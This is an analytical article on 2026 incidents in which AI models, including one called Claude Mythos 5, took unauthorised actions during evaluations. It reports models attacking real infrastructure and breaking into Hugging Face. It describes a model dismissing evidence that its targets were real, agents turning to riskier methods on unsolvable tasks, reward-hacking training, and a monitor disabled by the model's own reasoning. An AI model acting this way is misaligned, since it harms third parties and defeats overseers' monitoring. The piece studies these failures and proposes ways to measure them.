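Developers have moved towards blaming the models as well as the operations. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It withdrew that description in September because further tests had changed its view of why the models acted as they did. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but when researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

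The Hugging Face attack has produced a similar disagreement. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance, which may reflect the firm's business as a cybersecurity adviser. But according to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

A test at the UK AI Security Institute supports the view that the models were part of the problem. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a forgotten setting can't explain the series of unauthorised actions the model took online. The institute found no resulting harm, notified the people and platforms affected, and published a report giving the number of incidents and when it detected them.

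However, some of the evidence about model behaviour also suggests operational failures. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, protections that OpenAI had left out of the original evaluation. The evaluation also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept trying, and some turned to riskier methods. Somebody who had checked the tasks beforehand might have removed the hopeless ones or given the agents an acceptable way to give up.

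Anthropic found a similar connection when it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. The model became willing to attack simulated systems to get a high score, and it misbehaved more than it had before the training. So poor quality control in training can lead to behaviour that surprises testers months later. Anthropic doesn't think this was the only cause of its incidents, and it found no single source of Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence.

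Better monitoring would have helped in some cases, but not all. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and staff had already let the evaluation continue after one alert. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but that one of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Few engineers from other industries will have used an alarm that could be disabled by the reasoning of the system it monitored.

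### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Companies could better distinguish problems of model behaviour from problems of containment by counting models' attempts to leave a test environment separately from successful breaches. The rate of attempts mostly measures model behaviour, while the share that succeed mostly measures containment. If newer models try more often but containment stops the same share, model behaviour is the growing problem. If attempts stay rare and a few badly configured environments account for nearly all breaches, the problem is operational. Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four in Irregular's evaluations, which suggests that the test setup mattered a great deal. Knowing how many models had accidental internet access and left real targets alone would also help.

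A fall in the number of incidents wouldn't settle the question, because the companies are changing their training, monitoring and containment at the same time. To separate the effects, they could compare newer and older models in the same sealed simulation, then test one model under the old and new controls. Anthropic has done part of this. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Before acting, both newer models correctly described the environment as simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

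To test the claim about experience, investigators would need to know how long each person who designed, approved or monitored a test had worked on production systems or in hazardous industries. They could then compare error rates across teams with similar tasks and deadlines. If experienced teams left the internet connected as often as other teams, hiring more experienced people would be a poor remedy. Experienced teams might also make fewer such mistakes only when they had the authority to delay a test, in which case that authority would matter as much as their experience.

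Outside scrutiny so far has mostly dealt with what happened and when companies knew. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by his office, US congressman Greg Casar objected that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. METR may be able to find out who was responsible for checking Irregular's environments, what work they had done before, and whether anyone had given them time to do the checks. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, gives it access to employees who are free to share confidential information.
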